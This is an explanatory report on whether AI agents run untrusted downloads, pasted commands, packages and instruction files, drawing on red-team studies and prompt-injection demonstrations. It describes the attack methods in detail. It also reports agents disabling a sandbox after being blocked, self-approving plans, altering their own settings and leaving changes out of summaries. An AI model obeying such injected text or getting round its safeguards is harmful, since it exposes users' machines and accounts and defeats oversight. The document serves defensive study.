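# Computer-use agents and untrusted downloads: do they notice the warning signs before running a file?

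## What does it mean for an agent to run an untrusted file?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a user's task by reading a screen or page and clicking, typing or running commands. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which develop Claude, GPT and Gemini, publish instructions for building one. People use these agents to fill in forms, compare prices and test websites, and some agents can also install software. An agent that can install software can also download and run the wrong file, and a malicious program may then copy the user's documents, record passwords or give a stranger control of the machine. Most people have learned, some better than others, to look for warning signs before running a file from the internet, and researchers have begun to test whether agents do too.

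An untrusted file is one whose source or contents neither the user nor the agent has good reason to rely on, though it may be harmless. Running, or executing, a file means having the computer carry out the instructions in it. The steps that usually come first don't normally do this. Downloading puts a copy on the disk, unpacking takes the file out of a compressed archive, and opening normally just displays it in another program. However, opening a document can sometimes run code too. A spreadsheet can contain small programs, called macros, that start when someone opens it, and a flaw in a PDF reader can allow code hidden in a PDF to run.

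### The action loop

An agent consists of a language model that chooses each action and an ordinary program that performs it on a real or virtual computer. The developer who deploys the agent usually writes this program. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a documentation page for developers, the program starts by sending the model the user's request. The model returns an action, such as a click at a particular point on the screen. The program performs the action and sends back the result, which is a screenshot or a short text. The model uses the result to choose its next action, and the cycle repeats until the model replies in plain text or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same loop. In Google's *Computer Use*, the program also sends the current web address with each new screenshot.

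The model may not see the screen between actions. Claude can return a click, some typing and a screenshot request together, and the program runs them in order. Because such a batch can complete a multistep operation in one turn, Anthropic tells developers who want a human to approve consequential actions to put the check before each action in the batch. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result.

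Not every agent relies on the mouse. Claude typically works with a command line as well, where it can download and start a program without opening a window. OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra operate the interface by writing short scripts, each of which can contain many actions. If a script downloads a file and then runs it, the model has no chance to reconsider between the two steps unless the developer builds one in.

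### From search to execution

*Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) bases one of its tests on an ordinary user request to install a VPN client. A VPN (virtual private network) sends a computer's internet traffic through an encrypted connection to another server, and the client is the program that sets up this connection.

The agent begins with a search. The results may include the publisher's own site, advertisements, reviews and forum threads, and strangers wrote much of this. The agent then has to choose a site, and this is where a careful person would first pause, to compare the web address with the company's name. The attack that Li and colleagues designed targets this choice. The agent finds a post on Reddit, a familiar platform, that directs it to a site the attacker controls.

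The agent then clicks a button to download the file, and the browser saves it, perhaps after showing a warning. A person might glance at the file's name and size at this point. If the file is an archive, the agent unpacks it.

The file then needs permission to run. On Linux, a newly downloaded program generally will not start until someone separately marks it as executable. Windows and macOS have their own checks on downloaded programs. A VPN installer also tends to ask for an administrator's password because it has to change network settings, and this request makes many people stop and think even if they clicked through everything else.

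Execution is the last step, and the only one that the user cannot reliably undo by deleting the file. Once the program is running, it can act regardless of what the model would conclude from the next screenshot. With a VPN, the agent must also decide whether to connect. Even a client that works as advertised routes the user's traffic through someone else's server, and an untrustworthy operator can learn a lot from that traffic.

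OpenAI and Google both give developers guidance on when an agent should stop for the user's approval, but they place the stop at different points. OpenAI tells developers to have the agent ask immediately before it installs or runs newly downloaded software, and before it changes VPN settings. General permission in the original request is enough for some lesser actions, such as logging in to a site the user named, but not for these two. If the browser shows a security warning about a site's connection, the user has to take over to get past it. Google's sample rules stop the agent earlier, before it downloads or saves any file from the web, and also before it accepts a licence agreement. Stopping before the download keeps the file off the machine until the user approves it, but also interrupts the user for routine files such as train timetables and bank statements. OpenAI's later stop interrupts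 the user less often but leaves an unexamined file on the disk.

Either pause works only if somebody is there to answer. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* presents a browser inside the company's desktop app that lets users hand off the web part of a task. Handing off work is the attraction of an agent, but it also means the user may not be watching when the agent reaches a page that would have made a person hesitate.

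### Three situations that look alike

An agent can end up running a bad file in quite different ways, and a result about one is weak evidence about the others.

In the simplest case, the user asks for a legitimate program and the agent finds a harmful imitation or an altered version of the real one. The agent should reject this copy and keep looking for the real program. Refusing the whole task would also be a failure, because the user does want the software installed.

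In an unrequested download, a web page contains instructions for the agent to download and run something unrelated to its task. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions from content it reads rather than from its user. Anthropic describes the browser version as instructions hidden in a webpage that try to redirect Claude, but the text need not be hidden. Willison (2024) describes a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which visible text on a web page told an early version of Claude's computer use to download and launch a supposed support tool. The agent should ignore such instructions and continue its task, or stop and tell the user.

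The user may also knowingly take a risk, such as by asking for a pirated copy of an expensive program. In that case no page has deceived the agent about what the user wants, but it is unclear whether the user understands the danger and how far the agent should warn, ask or refuse. OpenAI advises developers to treat what the user types as valid intent even when it is high-risk, though the confirmation before running new software still applies.

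A bad copy and an unrequested download can be hard to distinguish, because installation pages consist largely of instructions. A genuine VPN publisher also tells visitors to click here, open the file and follow the steps, and an agent that ignored every instruction on a page could not install anything. The two cases differ in whether the instruction serves the task the user set. The test by Li and colleagues has features of both. The agent has a reason to look for a VPN client, but the forum post and the malicious site also contain text written to steer it. An agent that fails such a test may have misjudged the site, obeyed the injected text, or both, and we cannot tell which from the outcome alone.

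A user might copy a tutorial containing a download link into the chat. OpenAI counts pasted text as third-party content, which gives no permission by itself, even though the user put it there.

Results are hard to interpret when researchers group these situations together. If an attack success rate counts both downloads the user never requested and pirated software the user asked for, it combines cases where the agent disobeyed the user with cases where it obeyed. A false refusal rate makes sense only for tasks the agent should have completed.

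### Red flags, and what a screenshot shows of them

A red flag is an observable sign that a source or file may be unsafe. Most belong to one of five kinds.

| Kind of red flag | Example | What a screenshot shows | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The web address does not match the named publisher | The address, if the picture includes the address bar | The final address after any redirects, against the publisher's known site |
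| Publisher | The file has no digital signature, or an unrelated company's | A name and logo, which anyone can copy | The signature itself |
| File type | A program arrives where the user expected a document | The file name, if it is legible and complete | The file's real format |
| Page wording | The page tells visitors to switch off their antivirus software | The wording, where it falls inside the picture | The rest of the page text |
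| Mismatch with the task | A program starts downloading while the agent compares prices | The download notice, if one appears | The user's request, or the user |

A digital signature is a cryptographic mark that ties a file to the holder of a certificate and shows whether anyone has changed the file since it was signed. The signature and the download address are part of the file's provenance, the record of where the file came from and who published it. Very little of that record appears on the download page, and the people behind a fake site control every word and image there.

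The screenshot an agent receives may not even include the web address. An agent that controls a whole desktop receives an image of the full display, which normally includes the browser's address bar. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, which controls only web pages, the screenshot shows only the page. The model receives the address separately as text, along with a notice of each download that gives the final address after redirects and sometimes the file's size and location. Text can serve the agent better than a picture because it gives the address exactly, but the developer has to write the program that passes this information on. By contrast, an earlier OpenAI agent had no separate tool for navigation and used the search bar and back button it could see on the screen, according to OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025).

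Low resolution can also hide warning signs. Developers often shrink screenshots before sending them to the agent, which can make small text illegible. Anthropic gives file names in a sidebar as an example and provides a zoom action that returns part of the screen at full resolution. In a reduced image, the agent can miss a one-letter difference from the real address, or the last few characters of a file name that show the file is a program. It has to zoom in to notice these details, and it needs a reason to do so.

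None of these signs proves that a file is harmful. Small software projects often distribute their work through hosting services whose addresses do not contain the project's name, and volunteers may not pay for a signing certificate. Legitimate VPN clients ask for administrator access, and legitimate companies write pushy download pages. A harmful file may also show none of these signs, because an attacker can register a plausible address, copy a publisher's design, or break into the publisher's real site and replace the file there. A valid signature identifies who signed a program but does not show that the program is safe.

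Suppose, to illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, that 1 download in 1,000 is harmful, and that a certain red flag appears with 80% of harmful files and 5% of legitimate ones. In 100,000 downloads, the flag would appear with 80 harmful files and 4,995 legitimate ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged files would be harmful. If a second flag had the same rates and was independent of the first, about 20% of the files with both would be harmful. With a third such flag, the share would be about 80%. Real flags are not independent, since a hobbyist's program may well have both an odd address and no signature for the same innocent reason, so each further flag adds less than this arithmetic suggests.

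The meaning of a flag also depends on context. Li and colleagues illustrate the general point with a credit card number, which an agent may properly enter at a shop the user chose but must not give to a scammer, although the digits are the same. Clicking a download button can likewise be appropriate or harmful, and a checker that examined only the click could not tell which.

An agent can often act well without determining whether a file is harmful. OpenAI tells developers that the agent should stop and ask the user when something on the screen looks like phishing, a prompt injection or an unexpected warning, so suspicion is enough. If a page contains instructions to download a file the user never requested, the agent doesn't need to examine the file, because nobody with the authority to request it has done so. The decision is harder when the user wants a program and the agent may have found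 a bad copy of it, because the agent then has to judge whether the file is the program the user wants.

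## Did early agents run files from obviously suspicious websites?

At least one did. Li and colleagues reported in February 2025 that Anthropic's Computer Use, an early desktop agent, downloaded and ran a program from a website designed to look suspicious in 10 out of 10 trials. It is harder to tell why it failed, because the user had asked for the program and the researchers never gave the agent a legitimate download for comparison.

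### The VPN test

The researchers tested whether they could manipulate an agent into running a malicious file, and whether the agent would recognise a suspicious website. They created an executable file and put it on a site designed to look malicious. In an earlier test, where they tried to obtain credit card numbers, they had worked to make their site look like a real business. They did the opposite here because a convincing VPN site would have made the test hard to tell apart from an ordinary installation.

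The simulated user request described the file as a VPN client and told the agent to download it and connect. The researchers also wrote Reddit posts that directed the agent to the website, where it found similar instructions and a download button. Computer Use operated a Linux system inside a Docker container, a type of sandbox. In every trial, the agent started at one of these posts and ended up running the file.

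Li and colleagues call the site deliberately suspicious and mention "obvious red flags", but they do not list the flags, which makes the result harder to judge. The site may have had an odd address, a crude design or no company name, and some of these would be much easier than others for an agent to notice in a screenshot. The researchers also don't report what the agent wrote while it worked, so readers can't tell whether it never noticed that the site was strange or noticed and carried on anyway, which would be a different failure.

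The researchers also planned to test MultiOn, an agent that worked inside the browser. They were going to offer it a file named "VPN" with no extension, as a substitute for a virus, and see whether it would download the file and try to open it. MultiOn went offline after changes at the company, before they had begun to record success rates. They reported only that in earlier tests it reliably downloaded and opened an untrustworthy PDF. They give no count for those tests, and opening a PDF is not the same as executing a program. In their introduction, the researchers say they convinced "the web agents" to download and execute files, but only Computer Use executed one.

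### Which model ran the file

The VPN test probably used the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 22 October 2024. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues name the product but not the model. They cite the announcement that launched the product, Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), which offers only that model for computer use. The AI Agent Index, a public database of agents, also lists it as the product's model in the entry *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*.

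Anthropic described computer use at the time as experimental and error-prone, and encouraged developers to begin with low-risk tasks. The model completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, when it relied on screenshots alone, and 22.0% when Anthropic allowed it more steps. It still visited the site, downloaded the file and ran it every time, so users could not have relied on its mistakes to protect them.

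The result almost certainly describes a model from 2024, and developers have since had plenty of time to train their models against this sort of attack. It is therefore weak evidence of how a current agent would behave on the same site.

### How much ten trials can tell us

The agent ran the file in all ten trials, but with so few trials, its true rate could be below 100%. The exact 95% confidence interval is 69.2% to 100%. If the true rate were 69.2%, the agent would run the file in all ten trials only about 2.5% of the time (0.692^10 ≈ 0.025). Even at the low end of the interval, the agent would run the file in more than two thirds of such cases.

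However, "such cases" here means only repeats of the same request with the same site and the same kind of post. The interval accounts only for randomness in the model's choices. We would have learned more about suspicious sites in general from one trial on each of ten different suspicious sites, even if the count had been a little lower.

Li and colleagues also measured success only from the moment the agent reached the planted post, which is partway through the attack. They did not measure how often a search leads there, because that would have meant flooding popular forums with posts that real people might find. They say they would also test the full sequence from the search onwards, but they give no rate for it.

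The risk to a user depends on how often agents reach a planted post and how often they then run the file. If, hypothetically, 1 in 500 requests for a VPN client led an agent to a planted post, this attack would not harm 499 of the 500 users, even if every agent that reached the post ran the file. An attacker could raise that rate by posting more, and the researchers argue that a determined one would. But planted posts are probably harder to find in searches for a VPN, where there is a lot of competition, than in searches for something obscure. For the credit card test, the researchers invented a refrigerator brand so that search engines would turn up their posts.

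### The forum post and the direct link

In one version of the refrigerator test, the agent started at a Reddit post that contained only an instruction and a link to the shop's website. It entered the user's credit card number and address in all 10 trials. When the researchers gave the agent the link directly, the attack failed in all 10 trials.

If the route had made no difference, chance would produce a split as extreme as 10 to 0 in only about one in 92,000 such experiments. Li and colleagues conclude that the attack depends on agents' trust in established platforms.

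Trust in Reddit may explain the difference, but the two versions differed in more than the platform. The forum post included an extra instruction, written to sound as though the user wanted the agent to visit the site and finish the task there. The agent that went straight to the shop never read it. That agent saw only the shop's own text, which also tried to get it to fill in the form but evidently was not enough. The agent that saw the post may have needed to read the first instruction before it would follow the second. Testing the same post on an unknown website, or a Reddit post with a bare link and no instruction, would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

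Another observation in the paper fits the second explanation at least as well. The researchers varied the images, wording and forum names in their posts, and found that the simplest posts worked best. These had no images and little justification, and simply told the agent to visit the site. If the agent had been judging whether the post was trustworthy, a richer and more realistic post would probably have done better. The researchers give no success rates for the variants, so this is only weak evidence.

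Nobody tested whether the agent would also have refused the VPN file if it had reached the site through a direct link instead of the forum post. The shop result may not carry over, because the shop asked for a card number, which nobody needs to provide to read a refrigerator's specifications. The VPN site offered what the user had requested, so the agent had a reason to download the file however it reached the page. A direct link from the user might even have looked like an endorsement.

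### Three explanations for one result

The agent in the VPN test may have missed the warning signs, or noticed them and followed the pages' instructions anyway. It may also have been doing what the user asked, since the user had called the file a VPN client and told the agent to install it.

The right fix depends on why the agent ran the file. If it cannot recognise a bad site, the developer could give it better information about web addresses and signatures, or train it on examples. If it treats text on a page as a command, it needs to learn whose instructions to follow, and getting better at recognising bad sites won't help. If it defers to the user's description of the file, it should probably go back to the user and say that the site looks wrong.

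In the paper's third test, the agent sent emails from the user's account asking the user's parents for money. It did so in all 10 trials, five for each of two versions of the email. The post for this test told the agent that it was an email-writing assistant and that the user was testing it. There was no suspicious file to overlook, and the user hadn't asked for anything of the kind. So this agent would sometimes do harmful things mainly because a page told it to. That could explain the VPN result without the other two explanations, though the test doesn't prove that it does.

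Li and colleagues made the site look suspicious so that they could treat the download as a lapse of judgement, but the user's request presented the file as legitimate, which makes that harder to justify. If a manager told an employee "this is our VPN client, download it and connect", and the download page was ugly, many people would assume that the company had a bad web designer.

The test also had no legitimate download as a control. If the agent had also run a genuine VPN client from its publisher's site in 10 out of 10 trials, that would show that the suspicious page made no visible difference to its behavior. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that the agent was willing to install software, but not whether it could tell one source from another. To separate the two, a test would need to change the site, the instructions and the request one at a time.

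### Would people have noticed?

Li and colleagues write that most humans would easily recognise their attacks, but they did not test any humans. Much of the paper's force depends on this claim, because falling for attacks that also fool people would be a more familiar weakness. A caption in The Decoder's *AI agents can be easily tricked into doing stupid things, study says* repeats the claim, stating that any human could see through the refrigerator site. The researchers also describe that site somewhat inconsistently. They crafted it carefully, with detailed specifications, a privacy notice and its own domain name, yet they count it among "obvious low-effort scam websites".

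The VPN site is a better candidate because it was built to look suspicious. No study has tested people on it, so we have to rely on studies of other suspicious programs, in which people did less well than one might hope.

The nearest comparison is a laboratory study. *I'm regretting that I hit run* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) gave 36 people a Windows laptop and six programs to judge, three of which were real malware. A third had no technical background, a third had a computing background, and a third worked in or had studied security. They could look at the files, search the internet and run the programs before deciding. Overall, they correctly judged 88% of the malware but only 62% of the harmless software.

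The malware score has to be read alongside the score on harmless software, because a person who called everything malicious would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. These participants called 88% of the malware and 38% of the harmless programs malicious, so they could tell the difference but raised many false alarms. In a second session, the researchers gave them a tool that showed which files a program was opening and which countries it was connecting to. Their score rose to 94% on malware, but only from 62% to 66% on harmless software. The researchers caution that the programs differed between sessions and that people may have learned from the first one.

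People did much worse when the malware looked professional. One sample, which secretly used the computer to mine cryptocurrency, came with a polished installer that displayed a progress bar. In the first session, only 41% of the non-technical participants identified it, compared with 83% of the security group. Some participants trusted file names, which anyone can make up, and some took the small shield that Windows places on a program's icon as a sign of safety, when it means that the program will ask for administrator rights.

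Compared with the VPN test, this study's conditions favoured the participants. Lit and colleagues told them to decide whether each program was legitimate, and half of the programs were malicious, far more than people meet in ordinary life. Many of the correct verdicts also came after the program had run. Participants recognised the ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files) when they saw it changing the files on the laptop, which would have been too late to prevent damage on a real computer. In the VPN test, an agent that ran the file and then declared it malicious would have counted as a failure.

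The study also provides little evidence about websites, because every file arrived through an imitation of Microsoft Teams, apparently from a coworker. The researchers did this so that the source of a file would not affect people's judgement. Participants had to judge the file and its behaviour, without a clue like the strange website that the agent had in the VPN test.

In *It's All About The Benjamins*, Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011) studied what people do when nobody has told them to look for malware. They advertised a task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, that required workers to download a program and let it run for an hour. The researchers named a fictitious university project but did not explain what the program did, and they hosted the program on a privately registered domain with no link to any university. Workers could not tell that it was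 harmless. When the task paid one cent, 22% of those who viewed it ran the program, and when it paid a dollar, 43% did. Across all five payment levels, the task had 2,854 views, and at least 965 people ran the program.

About 70% of the participants who completed a survey afterwards understood that it was dangerous to run unknown programs from the internet, though all of them had just done so. Half of the downloads also asked for administrator access, which made recent versions of Windows display a warning, but Christin and colleagues found that the warning had no observable effect. Perhaps 17 people, or 1.8% of those who ran the program, used a virtual machine as a precaution, and some of these may only have been Mac or Linux users who needed Windows for the job.

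Workers on a discussion forum decided that the task was legitimate because the researchers paid on time and antivirus software did not flag the program. Neither fact showed that the program was safe. The workers looked for reassurance in a stranger's post, much as an agent might, although they at least had other workers' experience to go on.

Studies of everyday browsing suggest the same, though in less detail. According to NC State University, David Sharek, Cameron Swofford and Michael Wogalter found in 2008 that most people did not behave cautiously when shown fake pop-up warnings of the kind attackers use to push harmful downloads. Help Net Security's *How human behavior affects malware and defense measures* describes a pilot study of people's own computers, all running the same regularly updated antivirus program. Of these computers, 38% encountered malware and 20% became infected. The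 most technically sophisticated users were most at risk. The study does not report how many infections began with someone running a suspicious download.

These percentages aren't comparable with the agent's 10 out of 10. The Mechanical Turk figures include everyone who viewed the task, many of whom may have ignored it because the pay was poor. The people in the laboratory were classifying programs and had no other job to finish. Some people would quite likely have refused the VPN file where the agent did not, and the researchers may be right that most would have. But in the Mechanical Turk experiment, people who knew the risk took it for a dollar, so even if most humans recognised the VPN site as suspicious, we still wouldn't know how many of them would have gone ahead.

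### Rehberger's demonstrations

Johann Rehberger, the security researcher whose demonstration Willison described, published his own account, *ZombAIs*, on his blog Embrace The Red within days of the launch of Computer Use in October 2024. *ZombAIs* includes some failed attempts as well as the one that worked.

Rehberger hosted a program that would give him remote control of any computer that ran it, then made a web page to steer Claude into running it. On his first try, Claude followed an instruction on the page and ran a command. But when he tried to have it fetch the program through the command line, Claude objected that the address was untrusted and the action potentially dangerous. He then wrote a simpler page, with a single sentence asking the reader to download a "support tool" and launch it, and Claude clicked the link in Firefox.

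Claude did not find the file in the downloads folder, so it ran a search and located it. It then changed the file's permissions so that Linux would run it, and started the program. The program connected to Rehberger's server, which gave him control of the machine. Having to change the permissions might have made a person wonder what the file was, but Claude treated it as another obstacle to finishing the task.

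Rehberger's test helps answer the questions that the VPN test left open. His page did not rely on Reddit's reputation, so an agent could run a malicious program without a trusted forum being involved, though the same may not be true of giving out credit card numbers. The user had not asked for the program either, so a wish for software can't explain why Claude ran it. Claude's caution seems to have depended on how the request looked, since it objected to an untrusted address when asked to download from the command line but complied when asked to click a link, even though the program was no safer.

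However, Rehberger's one success doesn't show how often the attack works, which could be 5% of the time or 95%. He was trying to find out whether the attack was possible, so he changed his approach until something worked. He doesn't say how many attempts he made or how often the final version succeeded.

Rehberger repeated the attack the following year on OpenHands, an open-source agent popular with programmers. In Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*, he reports that he used the same page, changed only the program, and "it just worked". The user's prompt only asked OpenHands to visit the website, but it downloaded and ran the program, which again gave him control of the machine. (He also got OpenHands to paste commands from a page into its terminal, which is a different kind of attack.) He doesn't name the model OpenHands was using, and the result is hard to generalize without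 it because users choose which model the agent runs on. Rehberger reported the problem to the developers in March 2025 and published it in August.

Google's coding agent, Jules, did much the same in a test that Rehberger shared with Google in May 2025. The test, described in Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent*, involved no suspicious website. The user asked Jules to look into a GitHub issue, a post where people report bugs or request changes to a software project, and the issue contained the instructions. Jules drew up a plan that included the malicious steps and showed it to the user for approval. If the user did not respond, Jules approved the plan itself, after 20 seconds at first and after 120 seconds when Rehberger last checked. It then downloaded and ran the program, with unrestricted access to the internet. Jules asked for approval only at the start of a session, so if the user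 gave it another task later in the same conversation, it started without showing a plan.

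## What happens with pasted commands, packages and instruction files?

An agent can put harmful code on a computer without downloading anything that looks like a program. It can paste a command from a web page into a terminal, the window where people type commands. It can install a package, which is a bundle of ready-made code for use in other software. It can also follow instructions in a text file. Coding agents, which write and run software for programmers, routinely do all of this, so these actions alone are not much of a warning.

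A pasted command also lacks several of the usual warning signs. It has no icon or file extension to show that it is a program. The browser gives no download warning, because the terminal fetches the code. In Rehberger's support-tool demonstration, Claude had to change a file's permissions before Linux would run it. A pasted command can avoid that step by passing text from the internet to a program that already has permission to run. Many legitimate developers ask people to install their tools this way, so an agent that refused every such command would be little use to a programmer.

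### Pasted commands

Criminals were using pasted commands against people before Rehberger tried them on an agent. He explains the trick, known as ClickFix, in Embrace The Red's *AI ClickFix*. A web page claims that something is broken or that visitors must prove they are human. When a visitor clicks a button, the page copies a malicious command to the clipboard, then shows instructions for opening a terminal and pasting it. Attackers often insert the fake check into a legitimate website that they have broken into, so the web address would still match the company's name.

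Rehberger showed his version at a workshop in San Francisco on 15 May 2025, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Claude clicked the button on a fake verification page, and the click copied the command. The page then displayed a picture of the terminal's icon. Claude found the icon on the desktop, opened the terminal, pasted the command and ran it. The command fetched further instructions from a website Rehberger controlled. ChatGPT had written the page, with only a few adjustments by hand.

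He built several variations and says that "pretty much all of them worked". Refusals were rare, but he again gives no success rate or number of attempts.

The few refusals almost disappeared after Rehberger changed two pieces of wording that had made the page resemble a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. He suspects that Anthropic had trained Claude to hand CAPTCHAs over to the user. If he is right, Claude's refusals had little to do with the danger of running an unknown command from a stranger. Rehberger gives no counts from before and after the changes, so his explanation remains a guess.

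Claude may not have known what it was pasting. Screenshots don't show the clipboard's contents, so an agent can paste and run a command it has never read. A careful agent could paste the text into a document first, or read it in the terminal before pressing Return. However, Rehberger also displayed the command as ordinary text on the page and asked the agent to type it, and this worked "pretty well" too. An agent has to read a command to type it, so the hidden clipboard can't fully explain why Claude ran the command.

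Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a newer test in which the company Forever Security attacked Cursor, a code editor with an agent and its own browser. The developer saw a harmless-looking button on a web page, while the agent read a command hidden behind it. The agent asked to run the command, and the developer could approve by pressing one key. Cursor's sandbox blocked the first attempt, so the agent turned off the sandbox and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so.

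The command only opened the computer's calculator. Whether the attack worked depended on the model, and it didn't work every time. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October 2026. Still, a user who watched the screen throughout would have seen nothing wrong with the page, and their only clue would have been the approval request.

### Why agents obey instruction files

Programmers tend to give coding agents the same background repeatedly, such as which tools a project uses and how to run its tests. They can write it once in a plain-text file called AGENTS.md in the project's folder. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reads this file before it starts work. Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code, has its own version called CLAUDE.md. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md in folders without a CLAUDE.md since September 2026.

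An agent obeys an instruction file such as AGENTS.md because the file exists to give it instructions. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that agents treat these instructions as trusted by design, as they do other project configuration files. This makes an injected instruction hard to recognise. An agent reading a web page can start by assuming that a stranger wrote the text, but when it reads an AGENTS.md, it assumes that the text came from the user or somebody the user trusts. The text itself doesn't show whether that is true.

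In a test, NVIDIA's security team wrote a malicious code library and added it to a small project. When the library detected that it was running inside Codex's environment, it created an AGENTS.md file that told Codex to add a five-minute delay to the project's program and to leave the change out of its summary for the developer. A developer who relied on the summary would not have known about the delay.

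OpenAI acknowledged the finding but concluded that it did not add significantly to the risk of using a compromised library. This objection is reasonable, because an attacker whose library runs on the machine can already do harm without the agent's help. The objection would not apply to an attacker who could plant the file without running code first.

### The file in the Downloads folder

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported an instruction file that told a coding agent on a customer's computer to install malware. The firm's software had stopped the agent from installing function-color, a known malicious package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Forever Security researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet traced the instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. Nobody knew how the file had got there. Forever Security sells monitoring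 for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

The researchers believe the location matters because a web page can save a file to Downloads without a click, and can choose its name and contents. Operating systems block a program downloaded this way until the user approves it, but they don't block text files. Forever built a page to demonstrate the download, and *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried it and received an AGENTS.md containing harmless text. Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such files without asking by default, while Brave asked for approval.

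Forever describes the download as silent, but Chrome, Edge and Firefox show a notification. A person at the screen might wonder why a website had just sent them a text file with that name, but if an agent is browsing, there may be no one to see the notification. Nobody has established that the customer's file arrived this way.

The attack also requires someone to start an agent in the Downloads folder, which people do to tidy it up or to work on something they have just downloaded. Forever says that about half of its customers run a coding agent there. But its customers are companies, and a company might count because of a single employee, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people are at risk. VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) also reports that Claude Code alone started more than 1,300 sessions from the folder on customers' machines, but it is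 hard to know whether that is a lot without a total for all folders.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that when researchers opened Codex in the same folder as the file and gave it any task, it first changed its own settings and then installed the package. Codex obeys an AGENTS.md only if it trusts the folder, and it begins to trust Downloads after the user has worked there. The settings apply to the whole computer, so every later session would run the attacker's command in any project, even if the user deleted the file.

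Most of the file consisted of dull engineering guidelines. The instruction to install the package came near the end and was presented as routine setup for the user's task. The researchers say the file's length and tone helped, because Codex refuses a short request to install a package. It apparently accepted the instruction in this longer file, although the package was no safer.

The file contained signs that something was wrong. Besides the unrelated package and the change to Codex's settings, David reports that it included an instruction to start a second Codex session with the approval prompts and the sandbox switched off. A project might legitimately need an unfamiliar package, but it is hard to think of a good reason for engineering guidelines to remove the user's protections.

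In the firm's tests, Codex ran the planted code in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, inside an isolated virtual machine. The figure therefore measures how often Codex would follow the file's instructions to run code, and is only weak evidence of what the malware would have done afterwards. David notes that the campaign behind function-color delivers malware to Windows systems, but the planted file used a macOS tool to start the installation. It isn't clear how much harm the package would have done on a Mac.

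### A different attack on Claude Code

To find out whether Claude Code was also vulnerable, Weizman and Samet wrote their own CLAUDE.md file, inspired by the attacker's but with a quite different request. Claude Code sends requests over the internet to Anthropic's model. In the file, the researchers asked the agent to save a small settings change that would send those requests to their server instead, and they described the server as a company's internal gateway.

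Claude made the change about 50% of the time. Claude Code sends the user's login token with every request. The token proves that the user has already signed in, so when the researchers reused a captured one, Anthropic's service treated them as the victim. This let them take over the account without running any code on the victim's computer.

The change could also let the researchers run code later, because the next time Claude Code started in the folder, their server could pose as the model and send it commands. In about a fifth of tests, they ran code in the same session by getting Claude Code to start a helper agent that connected to their server immediately. VPNLab puts the rate of code execution at about half, but Help Net Security quotes the researchers using the 50% figure for the settings change, and David uses it for the leaked token.

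The 90% and 50% figures come from different files that asked for different things, so they don't show whether Claude Code is safer than Codex. Codex might have refused the gateway change more or less often than Claude did. The researchers say that Claude was much harder to fool, and they may be right, but to compare the products they would have to run both files on both agents and count the same outcome.

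The percentages are also rough. Help Net Security doesn't give the number of trials for either one, and it names the products but not the models behind them. The "more than 90%" of attempts in which Codex ran the code could mean 10 of 11, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 59% to nearly 100%, or 91 of 100, with an interval of about 84% to 96%.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment on the research, according to VPNLab, though both advise people to start agents from a project's own folder. Forever says the companies have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. This argument serves Forever's interests, since it sells protection from outside, although the researchers also say that nobody needs to buy anything to follow their advice. The argument also isn't entirely convincing, because Codex already distinguishes between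 trusted and untrusted folders, so OpenAI could presumably stop treating Downloads as trusted just because the user has worked there.

A similar disagreement arose over another of Forever's findings, that a file in a malicious project could read the rest of the disk. Anthropic and Microsoft declined the firm's reports because users must first agree to trust the project's folder. Weizman told Help Net Security that agents are unusable in an untrusted folder, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". If that is true, users agree because they want to use the agent, and their agreement is little evidence that they have read the files.

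### Packages and skills

Installing a package often runs code from that package. The agent usually needs only the package's name, which it passes to a package manager, a program that fetches the package from a public registry such as npm. The agent never visits a download page, and harmful packages come from the same legitimate registry as safe ones.

Software documentation sometimes tells readers to install packages that don't exist, and anyone can register the missing names. In 2026, Alon Hertz and fellow researchers registered a handful of these names and published packages that would contact their server from any machine that ran them. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that the first connection came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour. A few dozen more followed, from other large companies and startups.

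The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation. These records showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. None of the three developers responded to requests for comment. The packages were harmless, but a criminal could have registered the same names and published malware.

The experiment is valuable because it took place on real company networks, where nobody had set the agents a test. But it gives no attack success rate. We don't know how many agents read the same documentation and declined to install the package, or how many of the installations a person had approved.

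A careful reader might not have done better. The documentation was genuine and the package had exactly the name it gave, so checking for a misspelling, which catches many fake packages, would have found nothing. The agent would have had to look at the registry's record, which showed that the package was newer than the documentation recommending it. It could also have checked whether the publisher was connected to the project. Reading the package's code before installing it might have revealed the message to an unknown server.

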